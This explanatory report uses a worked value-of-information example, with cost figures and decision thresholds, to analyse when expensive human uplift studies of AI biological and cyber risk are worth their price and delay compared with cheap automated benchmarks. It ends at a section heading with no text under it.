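# When a Costly Human Study of AI Risk Is Worth Commissioning: Value of Information, Decision Thresholds and Delay

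## Cheap tests and human studies of AI risk, and what each costs

AI companies, governments and independent research groups test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Most of these tests are automated. Software gives the model a fixed set of problems, known as a benchmark, and scores its answers. In other tests, people attempt a task with the model's help or judge what the model produces. Tests with people come closer to measuring what a person could do with the model, which is the main concern, but they cost far more and take weeks or months.

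A *cheap proxy* is an automated test whose score stands in for a real-world capability that is expensive to measure directly. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model answers written virology questions by selecting all the correct options from a list. A good score suggests, but does not prove, that the model could help someone who is stuck on laboratory work. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, describes a range of such tests, from simple multiple-choice exams to long computer tasks in a simulated research environment.

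An *uplift study* is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without AI, usually by assigning them at random. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define uplift as the ratio of the performance of people who have the model to that of people who have only ordinary tools such as web search, so a ratio of 1 means that the model adds nothing. Some organisations use the word more loosely for any gain in human performance, while the UK's AI Safety Institute has reserved it for harmful tasks, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026).

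*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, run by the research nonprofit Active Site. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the construction of a virus. Assessors who did not know which group a sample came from checked the results. AI access made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks. Most uplift studies are smaller. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies, which had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of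 110.

In an *expert-graded study*, specialists score outputs such as written plans or answers. For example, Google asked domain experts to judge whether two of its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A study can be of both kinds, such as when participants write plans with and without AI and specialists grade them. The term *human study* covers all of these.

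A developer uses the results to decide whether to release a model, whether to limit it to selected users, and how heavily to guard it. A government may use them to decide whether to restrict a model or warn the public about it. Many developers' policies include capability thresholds, which are levels of capability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. Strong safeguards are the costlier protections a developer applies once it treats a model as dangerous, such as filters that block questions about weapons. Luca Righetti of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in February 2026 that recent filters probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and that they can also block legitimate scientific questions.

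The wording of these thresholds favours human studies. Vaccaro and colleagues report that OpenAI has undertaken to track whether its models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats, and Anthropic to identify whether its models "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction. Both phrases describe a change in what people can do, which an uplift study measures directly but which someone would have to infer from a benchmark score.

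Until recently, benchmark scores were easy to interpret because they were low. If a model did worse than experts on biology questions, a developer could show with enough confidence that it was below the capability threshold. Models now beat experts on most of those benchmarks, so Righetti argues that benchmarks alone are no longer sufficient. A high score doesn't settle whether a model is dangerous, because a novice may still be unable to put its answers to use.

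### Prices

Few prices for these tests and studies are public. Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, gives one price for the trial and two for biology benchmarks. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) covers the cost of running automated tests, including agent benchmarks, in which a model works through a task in many steps. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, two of whom gave rough cost figures.

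| What the money buys | Price (US dollars) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The Active Site trial, 153 participants | 1.9 million | METR |
| Building LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark | 2.9 million | METR |
| Building the Virology Capabilities Test | 0.4 million (estimate) | METR |
| A planned neuroscience study of people working with AI | 300,000 (estimate) | Bo and colleagues |
| Computational work for one research paper | under 1,000 (estimate) | Bo and colleagues |
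| One run of one agent benchmark | 0.12 to 2,829 | Hugging Face |
| Nine models on nine agent benchmarks, one run each | about 40,000 | Hugging Face |
| The same with eight runs each | about 320,000 | Hugging Face |

Righetti concludes from the first three rows that cost is less of a barrier to trials than people assume. SecureBio takes the opposite view. It says that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a well-powered uplift study costs millions, and that running a finished benchmark on a new model costs a fraction of the development cost.

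Righetti's and SecureBio's figures barely conflict. The Virology Capabilities Test's cost falls inside SecureBio's range, and $1.9 million is close enough to "millions". LAB-Bench is the exception, and without it Righetti's own numbers would put the cost of a trial at almost five times that of a benchmark. The two sources price different things. Righetti compares the costs of setting up different instruments, while SecureBio is mostly interested in the cost of the next result.

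If a test costs F to build and m to run on each model, and it is run on n models before it goes out of use, each result costs F/n + m. At $400,000 to build and an assumed $3,000 a run, slightly more than the most expensive agent benchmark in the table, the Virology Capabilities Test costs $43,000 per result over ten models and about $136,000 over three. For LAB-Bench, the same calculation gives $293,000 and about $970,000. In these examples, the cost per result depends almost entirely on how many models the benchmark is used on before it saturates, meaning that models score so well that their results are no longer very informative.

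Righetti and SecureBio disagree about how long a benchmark stays useful. Righetti observes that models beat most benchmarks within months of publication. If much of a benchmark's value lay in showing that models were worse than experts, that value ends early, and the yearly cost of benchmarks comes closer to that of trials. SecureBio replies, in effect, that benchmarks typically last a few model generations, that overlapping benchmarks allow continuous measurement, and that even a saturated one can be informative. Righetti's estimate of useful life is right for a developer who wants to rule out danger, since a benchmark loses most of its use for that purpose when models pass the expert score. SecureBio's is fairer for tracking whether the latest model is better than the previous one.

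Trials also have fixed and marginal costs, and the marginal cost of testing another AI model depends on whether the trial is still running. Righetti writes that most of the cost of a trial is fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. Righetti counts four new frontier models that came out during the Active Site trial, and the organisers gave participants access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those two appeared. After the last session, this was no longer possible. One of the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that when reviewers ask about a different model, the researcher has to recruit a new group of people.

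Adding a model to the AI group costs little, but it doesn't produce a separate estimate for that model. Participants in the group could switch freely among models from three companies, so the trial produced one estimate for the whole selection. A separate estimate would require another group, and Hong and colleagues calculated that they needed about 75 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting the difference they expected. At the trial's average cost of about $12,400 per participant, a third group would cost roughly $0.9 million. The actual added cost would be lower because the budget already covered the design and much of the equipment, but it would still be far more than another benchmark run costs.

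Proxy tests can also be expensive. According to Hugging Face, one pass through PaperBench, in which an AI agent has to replicate 20 research papers from scratch, costs about $9,500. Repeating a test multiplies the cost, but a single run can be badly misleading. On one agent benchmark, performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when measured by consistency over eight runs. Running nine models on nine benchmarks eight times each would cost about a sixth as much as the Active Site trial. These benchmarks measure general ability rather than dangerous capability, so they indicate only the scale of what proxy tests for AI risk might cost.

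Prices for smaller text-based trials and for expert grading are harder to find, but the studies are often small. Vaccaro and colleagues list an OpenAI study with 100 participants, a RAND study with 15 teams, and two Anthropic studies with 24 and 30 participants. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a computer-based study with 10 novices from outside science and engineering and 47 with a technical background. None of these studies needed 153 people in a laboratory for eight weeks, so each probably cost well under $1.9 million.

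If 30 participants each write one plan, and two specialists each spend two hours grading every plan at an assumed $150 an hour, the grading costs $18,000, or $600 a plan. Replacing the specialists with an AI model may not save much. Automated grading on PaperBench costs $66 a paper with one model as the judge and about $830 with a more expensive one.

### Staff and time

The sessions of the Active Site trial took eight weeks, but the whole trial took four people more than a year. They had to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethics approval and recruit the participants. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. Righetti expects later trials to go faster now that the methods exist. He also argues that a shortage of skilled people, especially in operations, limits the number of trials more than money does.

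The survey by Bo and colleagues partly supports this. Researchers rated lack of time as the greatest barrier to studies with people, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by lack of funding at 2.3 and lack of participants at 1.8. But about 70% of those researchers worked in universities, and the survey covered all research with human subjects. The $300,000 study in the table never took place because the researcher who had planned it lost a major grant. Active Site, by contrast, had grants from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. Righetti's claim is plausible for organisations with backers like these. For a university group without them, lack of money may well be the greatest barrier.

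If he is right, a trial's budget understates the resources it uses. A team that spends a year on one trial cannot run another in that time, and a funder with $4 million may not be able to get two trials done.

Small studies are also slow. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory on a task that takes about three days, and they warn that such studies can take months to plan and run. In the computer-based study, the ten non-technical novices worked through their questions over two months. Preparation takes up much of the time, and it does not shrink in proportion to the number of participants. Developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

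### Costs outside the budget

Studies with human participants normally go through ethical review. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that a review board and a biosafety committee approved its trial and had to approve every later amendment, and that safety officers oversaw the participants throughout. Researchers told Bo and colleagues that ethics approval adds delay and can interrupt a project. Companies and nonprofits often have no review board of their own, which makes it harder for them to start a study.

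Suitable participants are scarce. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they recruit students or professionals and hope that the difference is small. Because specialists are expensive, one practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues used law students instead of practising lawyers. Such substitutions save money but make the result less relevant to the decision. The problem will probably get worse. Righetti expects studies of whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons to be substantially harder than studies of novices, because expert teams are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

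Finding a suitable task also takes effort, because AI can make little difference on a task that most people can complete without it. At Los Alamos, four of the five people with AI eventually completed the task, as did three of the five without it, though staff helped anyone who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues judge that finding a task that is both hard enough and realistic would require "an immense investment" in volunteers to try out candidate tasks.

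The subject matter is also dangerous. Nobody can responsibly ask volunteers to build a weapon, so researchers use harmless stand-ins. Romero-Severson and colleagues add that the task must stay harmless when a beginner gets it wrong, and that someone should watch the participants at all times. Active Site kept its tasks separate so that no participant carried out the whole sequence as one project, but participants still had up to 156 hours of practice at skills with both harmful and beneficial uses. This hazard is probably slight for novices, since universities teach the same basic skills to many students every year. It would be more serious in a study that asked experts to work on something new.

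Publishing a detailed account of where beginners failed and where AI helped them could help someone who wants to cause harm. Active Site's advisory board, which included specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, weighed this risk before it authorised publication. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, three were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons. A private result can still guide the developer that paid for it, but a regulator or a rival developer learns nothing from it. Benchmarks may also have to stay private if they closely match a particular threat, as SecureBio points out. Published reports can омit basic details too. One practitioner could not tell from developers' summaries whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

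Whoever decides on a model's release or safeguards will usually already have its scores from the cheap proxies. They must then decide whether, given those scores, a human study is worth the price and the delay.

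## How the value of information is calculated

A study is worth money to a developer if the developer can expect to make a better decision with the result than without it. Value-of-information analysis measures that improvement as the expected loss from acting now minus the expected loss from acting after seeing the result. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, written for public health modellers, gives this as the general definition.

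The main quantities date from 1961, when Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer published the textbook *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. *Value of Information* (2017) credits them with the value of perfect information, and *Evaluating the relative contribution of data sources in a Bayesian analysis* (2020) credits them with the value of sample information. In 1966 the engineer Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* examined how much a construction company bidding for a contract should pay to learn its rivals' lowest bid. A company that knew this figure would bid just below it if that still left a profit, and otherwise stay out. The information is worth the extra profit the company can expect from bidding this way.

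The *value of perfect information* is the expected gain from learning the truth before acting. The *value of sample information* is the expected gain from a fallible study, before subtracting its costs. The *net benefit of the study* is the value of sample information minus the study's price and the cost of delay. Paoli makes the same calculation for tests of toxic chemicals in *Background on Value of Information Analyses and Overview of Published Framework*, a presentation for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and subtracts the price and the cost of delay separately. The example below sets the cost of delay at zero.

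### Deciding without a study

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A developer has finished a model and has its scores on the cheap proxies. It can apply strong safeguards, which cost C = $30 million over the model's life, or release the model with only ordinary ones. If the model is dangerous, releasing it without strong safeguards causes H = $200 million in expected harm. For simplicity, we assume that strong safeguards prevent all of that harm, that a safe model causes none, and that the developer counts harm to other people as its own loss. Based on the proxy scores, the developer puts the prior probability of danger at p = 0.10.

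With strong safeguards, the developer loses C = $30 million whether or not the model is dangerous. Without them, it expects to lose pH = 0.10 × $200 million = $20 million. So if it has to decide now, it should go without them, even though there is a one in ten chance that this is a mistake. In general, the expected loss from the better option is min(pH, C). The two losses are equal at p = C/H = 0.15, which is the decision boundary, the probability of danger at which the best action changes.

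Now suppose that the developer could learn for certain whether the model is dangerous. If it is, the developer pays $30 million for strong safeguards. If it is safe, the developer pays nothing. Before it learns the answer, its expected loss is pC = 0.10 × $30 million = $3 million. The value of perfect information is therefore

min(pH, C) − pC = $20 million − $3 million = $17 million.

All of the $17 million comes from the 10% chance that the model is dangerous. In that case the developer spends $30 million to avoid $200 million of harm, a net saving of $170 million. Learning that the model is safe saves nothing, because the developer would have released it without strong safeguards anyway.

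No study of whether the model is dangerous can be worth more than $17 million to this decision. This limit, the value of perfect information, is a useful first check because it doesn't depend on how good the study is. If a proposed study costs more, there is no need to debate its design. The limit covers only the question of whether the model is dangerous. A developer that knew its model was dangerous might still be unsure how much harm would follow, and learning H exactly could have some further value. Statisticians use the term *partial* perfect information when an analysis resolves one unknown and leaves the others open.

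### What a fallible study is worth

Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose a human study correctly classifies 80% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. It costs $2 million, close to the price of the Active Site trial.

The developer first calculates the probability of each result. The study reports danger correctly with probability 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 and wrongly with probability 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09, so the total probability of a danger result is 0.17. It clears the model wrongly with probability 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 and correctly with probability 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, so the total probability of a clear result is 0.83.

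It then uses Bayes's theorem to find how probable danger would be after each result. This means dividing the probability of getting that result from a dangerous model by the total probability of the result:

- after a report of danger, 0.08 / 0.17 = 47%
- after a clearance, 0.02 / 0.83 = 2.4%

Even when this fairly accurate study flags a model, the probability of danger stays below a half because safe models are nine times as common as dangerous ones in this example. Out of 1,000 such models, the study would flag 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and 90 of the 900 safe ones.

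Next, the developer chooses the best action for each result. After a report of danger, the expected loss without strong safeguards is 0.47 × $200 million, or about $94 million, so the developer pays $30 million for them. More than half of these reports are false, but acting on them is still right because a miss costs much more than a false alarm. After a clearance, the expected loss without strong safeguards is 0.024 × $200 million, or about $4.8 million. This is well below $30 million, so the developer doesn't buy them.

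Finally, it averages over the two results. The expected loss with the study is 0.17 × $30 million + 0.83 × $4.8 million, which is $5.1 million + $4.0 million = $9.1 million. The expected loss without the study was $20 million, so the value of sample information is $10.9 million. Subtracting the study's $2 million price leaves a net benefit of $8.9 million.

This study falls $6.1 million short of perfect information. False alarms account for $2.7 million of the gap, since there is a 9% chance of spending $30 million on a safe model. Missed dangers account for the other $3.4 million, a 2% chance of losing the $170 million saving. For any p below the decision boundary, and any study good enough for the developer to act on its reports of danger, the value is

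p × s × (H − C) − (1 − p) × f × C,

where s is the share of dangerous models the study detects and f is the share of safe models it wrongly flags. The first part is what the developer gains from true alarms, and the second is what it wastes on false ones.

The developer can also check its inputs, because the two revised probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to the prior probability: 0.17 × 47% + 0.83 × 2.4% = 10%. If the developer expects the study to lower its estimate on average, then it doesn't believe its prior probability, or it has the study's error rates wrong.

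### Why a result has to be able to change the action

If the action that is best now would remain best after every possible result, the developer will take it with or without the study. The expected loss after the study, averaged over the results, then equals the expected loss today, so the study is worth nothing to this decision. If some possible result would make another action better, the study is worth the saving from switching multiplied by the probability of that result. In the example, only a report of danger changes the action. That report has a 17% chance, and switching then saves about $64 million, which again gives $10.9 million.

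Health funders have used this reasoning to limit what they pay for research. *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research* describes a proposed health programme that funders expect to prevent the loss of 1,868 disability-adjusted life years, a measure that combines early death and illness. Spending the same money elsewhere would prevent the loss of 1,500, so on current evidence the programme should go ahead. A study could change that decision only if it found that the programme would do less good than the alternative. Weighting the gain from switching in those cases by their probability gives an expected gain of 59 life years, which makes the study worth at most $17,800. The expected gain is much smaller than the programme's 1,868 life years because the study would probably not change the decision.

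A study can greatly reduce a developer's uncertainty and still have no value for the decision, if no result would change what the developer does. Suppose a different study of the same model never misses a dangerous model but clears only 35% of safe ones. There is a 31.5% chance that it will clear the model, in which case the developer will know for certain that the model is safe. Otherwise it will report danger, and the probability of danger will rise from 10% to 14.6%, which is still below the 15% boundary. The developer goes without strong safeguards in both cases, so the study's value is zero.

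A result can be valuable even when it leaves the developer less certain. When the earlier study reports danger, the probability of danger rises from 10% to 47%, so a developer that was fairly confident its model was safe now has almost no idea. This is the result that saves money, because it leads the developer to add strong safeguards. Uncertainty falls on average over the two results, but the size of that fall is a poor measure of what a study is worth.

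Value of information measures how much a study helps with decisions, and leaves out scientific interest. In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Skyrms begins with the possibility that knowledge is an end in itself, then sets out to explain why people also want it for making decisions. *Rounding up the usual suspects*, a paper on confirmation bias in epidemiology, uses value of information to measure the social usefulness of research, and gives a low value to studies that are unlikely to change a decision or whose effects on health and spending would be small. An uplift study might show at which steps beginners fail and why, which may well interest researchers. A funder can pay for that, but should not count the benefit as protection against a dangerous release. Findings can also help with later decisions about other models, which a calculation for a single release leaves out.

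### Good's theorem

The calculation never gives a free study a negative value. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in general in his 1967 note "On the Principle of Total Evidence". Ten years earlier, the philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on less is also correct relative to its evidence. Good answered that someone who looks at free evidence before choosing can expect to do at least as well as someone who doesn't, and better if the evidence might change the choice.

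The proof needs only one step beyond Bayes's theorem, and the example shows the whole proof. The table splits each action's expected loss, in millions of dollars, by the study's result. Each entry is the probability of a result multiplied by the expected loss if the developer takes that action after seeing that result.

| Result of the study | No strong safeguards | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
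| Reports danger | 16.0 | 5.1 |
| Clears the model | 4.0 | 24.9 |
| Total | 20.0 | 30.0 |

A developer that decides before the study has to choose a whole column, and the better column costs $20 million. A developer that decides afterwards can choose the smaller entry in each row, which costs $5.1 million + $4.0 million = $9.1 million. Choosing row by row can never cost more, because the developer can still pick the same column every time. The costs are equal only when the same column is best in every row. Good wrote the proof for gains, so he compared the largest entries instead of the smallest. The argument is the same for any number of actions and results.

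Others had reached the same conclusion earlier. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, and to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Leonard Savage proved this conclusion in 1954, in the book whose decision theory Good used.

The theorem depends on several assumptions, and a human study of AI risk can violate most of them. Good stated one himself when he wrote that his result holds "provided that the cost is negligible". The theorem therefore gives a developer a reason to read the benchmark scores it already has, but not to run a trial that costs $2 million and delays a release.

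Skyrms makes the theorem's other assumptions explicit. One is that the experiment must not change the situation it is about. He illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. A human study would break this assumption if it taught participants dangerous skills, or if it was too late for the developer to add safeguards by the time the study ended. The theorem also assumes a single decision maker, so it doesn't cover a result that leaks to an attacker or that a court later uses against the developer.

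The decision maker must also be sure that it will update its beliefs correctly and then take the best action. Many organisations follow fixed rules instead. Suppose the developer's policy requires strong safeguards after any report of danger, and it uses the study that detects every dangerous model but also flags 65% of safe ones. It would then pay for safeguards 68.5% of the time, at an expected cost of $20.55 million, compared with an expected loss of $20 million without any study. Even if the study were free, following the rule would leave the developer $550,000 worse off on average. *Evaluating the relative contribution of data sources in a Bayesian analysis* similarly warns that the standard calculation doesn't apply if the decision maker follows a conventional statistical test or a risk-averse rule. For a developer with a fixed policy, the calculation should use the action the policy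 will require after each result, even if another action would be better.

The theorem also assumes Savage's theory. Skyrms shows that it fails in evidential decision theory, which judges an action partly by what taking it would indicate about the world. His case is a version of Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone and leave a second box, which visibly holds $1,000. An evidential decision theorist would refuse an offer to look inside the closed box before choosing, because he knows that after looking he would take both boxes whatever he saw, and taking both is a sign that the closed box is empty. Release decisions are not much like this, because choosing safeguards gives a developer no new evidence about what its model can do.

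In practice, the developer may not be able to settle on one value for p. It might only be willing to say that the probability of danger is between 5% and 25%, a range that contains the decision boundary. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not carry over to people with such imprecise beliefs, under several plausible theories of how they should choose. The usual workaround is to repeat the calculation with different values of p, but where those values should come from is itself a large question.

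The theorem doesn't require the study to give a clear yes or no. Skyrms describes an extension by Paul Graves to experiences that only shift someone's probabilities, and argues that the theorem still holds as long as the person regards the coming change of belief as genuine learning. So it also covers an expert-graded study that leaves specialists somewhat more worried than before, if the developer trusts their judgement.

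### Statistical significance answers another question

Researchers usually report whether a difference between groups is statistically significant, meaning that a difference at least that large would be unlikely if there were no true effect. In *The irrelevance of inference* (1999), the health economist Karl Claxton argued against using statistical significance to decide whether to act. Dakin and Wordsworth summarise his argument in *Cost-minimisation analysis versus cost-effectiveness analysis, revisited*. They write that a health service should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not its advantage is statistically significant, and that uncertainty should mainly guide decisions about further research.

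The argument assumes that somebody has to choose. A doctor must either treat a patient or not, and both choices have consequences, whereas a scientist can decline to reject a hypothesis and leave the matter open. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a statistician who must take one of two buses to catch a train. One bus gets there on time 70% of the time and the other 67%, and the difference is far from statistically significant. The statistician should still take the first bus, because it is more likely to be on time and there is no third option.

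Dakin and Wordsworth apply this to a Scottish trial of fertility treatment with 580 couples. Insemination led to six more live births per 100 women than no treatment, with a p value of 0.09, at a cost of £5,604 for each extra birth. An analyst who treats the non-significant difference as zero will recommend no treatment because it is cheaper, and will conclude that more research is hardly worth paying for. An analyst who instead uses the expected benefit will recommend insemination if a birth is worth £10,000 or more. At £10,000 a birth, this analyst will value perfect information at £11.4 million over ten years of UK patients.

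By Claxton's reasoning, the lack of a significant difference in the Active Site trial is not enough by itself to justify going without strong safeguards. That decision depends on whether the probability of danger, given the trial's results, is above or below the decision boundary. *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* similarly notes that an insignificant difference in a sample cannot exclude a major difference in the population.

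Significance tests still matter because they set the study's error rates. A researcher who demands stronger evidence before reporting danger will flag fewer safe models but miss more dangerous ones. The table shows this trade-off for the running example. It assumes that the study's estimate of uplift follows a normal distribution with the same spread for safe and dangerous models, so only the cutoff changes.

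| Safe models wrongly flagged | Dangerous models detected | Value of the study ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42% | 6.9 |
| 5% | 68% | 10.3 |
| 10% | 80% | 10.9 |
| 20% | 90% | 9.9 |

With these numbers, the best cutoff happens to be very close to 10%. Using the conventional 5% instead costs the developer about $0.6 million, and a strict 1% costs $4 million. The best cutoff depends on p, C and H, but the conventional levels stay the same whatever those values are.

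The same applies to the number of participants, which Hong and colleagues chose based on the chance of detecting an effect. *Value of Information* describes the alternative of choosing the sample size with the largest net benefit. In the example, doubling the number of participants raises the value of the study from $10.9 million to $14.2 million. If the price also doubles, to $4 million, the net benefit rises from $8.9 million to $10.2 million. Doubling again raises the value to $16.3 million but the price to $8 million, so the net benefit falls to $8.3 million. These figures leave out every source of error except chance. A larger sample doesn't correct for tasks that are unlike the real threat, so the figures probably overstate the value of larger studies.

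Dakin and Wordsworth acknowledge a limit to Claxton's rule. When a decision is expensive to reverse, the choice of action and the choice of whether to do more research have to be made together. They describe a trial of nasal steroids for children with glue ear in which treatment seemed to cost only £347 per cure, but there was at most a 65% chance that it increased cures at all. They suggest that a health service might reasonably offer such a drug only as part of further research. Some AI releases are even harder to reverse, since a developer cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, after publishing them.

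Vickers and colleagues also warn that industry and others have used calls for more research to delay curbs on tobacco and pollution. A developer could similarly use a planned uplift study to avoid safeguards that its current evidence already justifies. Under the calculation here, a developer whose p was already above 15% should apply strong safeguards while it waits for the results, and drop them only if the study shows the model doesn't need them.

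### Has anyone done this for an uplift study?

No published value-of-information analysis of an AI uplift study appears to exist. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies with human participants from 2023 to 2026 that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their statistical methods range from simple descriptions to mixed-effects models, which allow for differences between participants and questions, but none is a calculation of what the study was worth to a decision. In the paper's own trial, 527 teams played attackers, and 67 experts assessed the results without knowing which group they came from. The trial compared the measured uplift with a threshold and found it below the threshold overall, though slightly above for radiological weapons. This comparison is more relevant to a decision than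 a test of whether there is any uplift, but it leaves out the cost of safeguards and the consequences of mistakes.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) comes nearer to a value-of-information analysis. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In this one, the developer estimates how much harm people would cause without its AI assistant, then how much they would cause with it, allowing for the time attackers would lose to its safeguards. The difference is the added risk from releasing the model, which is close to what the running example calls pH. A value-of-information analysis would also need the cost of stronger safeguards and the probability of each result a further study might give.

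Other fields have also been slow to use the method. Paoli lists papers going back to 1986 that discuss it for toxicology, but adds that applications to real problems are lacking. Estimating p and H is much harder than the arithmetic, which is unlikely to be the obstacle because the whole running example fits on one page. A company may also not want to publish its figure for p or H.

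## Decision thresholds: when a result could change the action

The study in the running example is worth $10.9 million to a developer that starts at a 10% probability of danger, but nothing to one that starts at 1% or 60%. Its value depends on how close the prior probability is to the decision boundary and whether a result could move the probability across it.

The boundary, p* = C/H = 0.15, depends only on the ratio of the cost of strong safeguards ($30 million) to the harm from a dangerous model released without them ($200 million). If both amounts were ten times as large, the boundary would stay at 0.15, but information would be worth ten times as much.

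Below the boundary, the developer plans to go without strong safeguards, so perfect information helps only if the model turns out to be dangerous. It is then worth p(H − C), or $170 million × p. Above the boundary, the developer plans to buy the safeguards, and perfect information is worth (1 − p)C, or $30 million × (1 − p), because it helps only if the model turns out to be safe. In this example, the value peaks at the boundary, p = 0.15, where both formulas give $25.5 million. At p = 0.5, where the developer is least sure about the model, perfect information is worth only $15 million, because buying safeguards is already clearly the better choice.

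Odds, the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety, make it easiest to see which results of a fallible study matter. A report of danger multiplies the odds by s/f = 0.80/0.10 = 8. A clearance multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − f) = 0.20/0.90, which is the same as dividing by 4.5. At the boundary, the odds are 0.15/0.85 = 0.176. A report of danger can therefore raise the odds from below the boundary to above it only if the prior odds are above 0.176/8 = 0.022, a probability of about 0.02. A clearance can lower them from above the boundary to below it only if the prior odds are below 0.176 × 4.5 = 0.79, a probability of about 0.44. If the prior probability is outside the range from 0.02 to 0.44, neither result changes the developer's action.

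| Prior probability of danger | After a report of danger | After a clearance | Value of perfect information ($ million) | Value of this study ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.5% | 0.2% | 1.7 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 47% | 2.4% | 17.0 | 10.9 |
| 0.15 | 59% | 3.8% | 25.5 | 17.9 |
| 0.30 | 77% | 8.7% | 21.0 | 8.7 |
| 0.60 | 92% | 25% | 12.0 | 0 |

These values exclude the study's $2 million price. With that price subtracted, the study has a positive net benefit only between about 3.6% and 41%.

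The table shows zero at both the top and bottom, for different reasons. At a 1% probability of danger, even perfect information is worth less than $2 million, so no improvement in the design could justify the price. At 60%, there is a 40% chance that the developer is about to spend $30 million on safeguards for a safe model, so it would be worth paying several million dollars to find out. But this study misses one dangerous model in five, so a clearance still leaves a 25% probability of danger, which is high enough to justify the safeguards anyway. If the study detected 95% of dangerous models and flagged the same share of safe ones, a clearance would lower the probability to 7.7% and the study would be worth $5.7 million. A developer that already leans towards safeguards should therefore pay for a study that rarely misses danger, while false alarms should matter more to one that leans against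 them.

### OpenAI's two-step rule

Developers don't publish p, C or H for their models, but some of their rules for ordering a study have a similar structure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological or chemical threats, and "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or can carry out the whole process itself through connected equipment. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

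Every model that OpenAI's policy covers first goes through "scalable evaluations", which are cheap proxies. Each evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI has set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold and recommend safeguards, or, if the scores stayed below their indicative thresholds, find that it has not. It can also ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous behaviour), outside assessments or a laboratory study.

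OpenAI considers a deep dive appropriate when the committee needs more evidence to make a recommendation. This is close to requiring that a result could change the action. But the policy does not include comparing the cost of a deep dive with what it might save, and a committee may feel it needs more evidence even when no available study is accurate enough to change its mind. OpenAI also uses deep dives to check whether the automated tests measure the right thing, which can be useful for later models even if the present decision is settled.

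In the running example, the study becomes worth its price when the probability of danger is about 3.6%, far below the 15% at which the developer should buy safeguards. This suggests setting the indicative threshold, the proxy score that triggers a study, where danger is a realistic possibility, well below the score at which safeguards become the better choice. A developer that waited until its proxies indicated a 15% probability would skip the study at 10%, where the net benefit is $8.9 million. OpenAI's wording, that the scores indicate a model "may have reached" a threshold, is compatible with a low setting, but it doesn't establish how low the setting is for each test.

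OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union and published in May 2026, adds to this policy without replacing it. It keeps the sequence of automated tests followed by expert evidence, but is more explicit that some proxy tests can help rule out a capability, while a model that passes them has not necessarily reached the threshold. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. It does not appear to have published the new version, and in September it was still judging models by the 2025 thresholds.

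### Why failing an easier test can be enough

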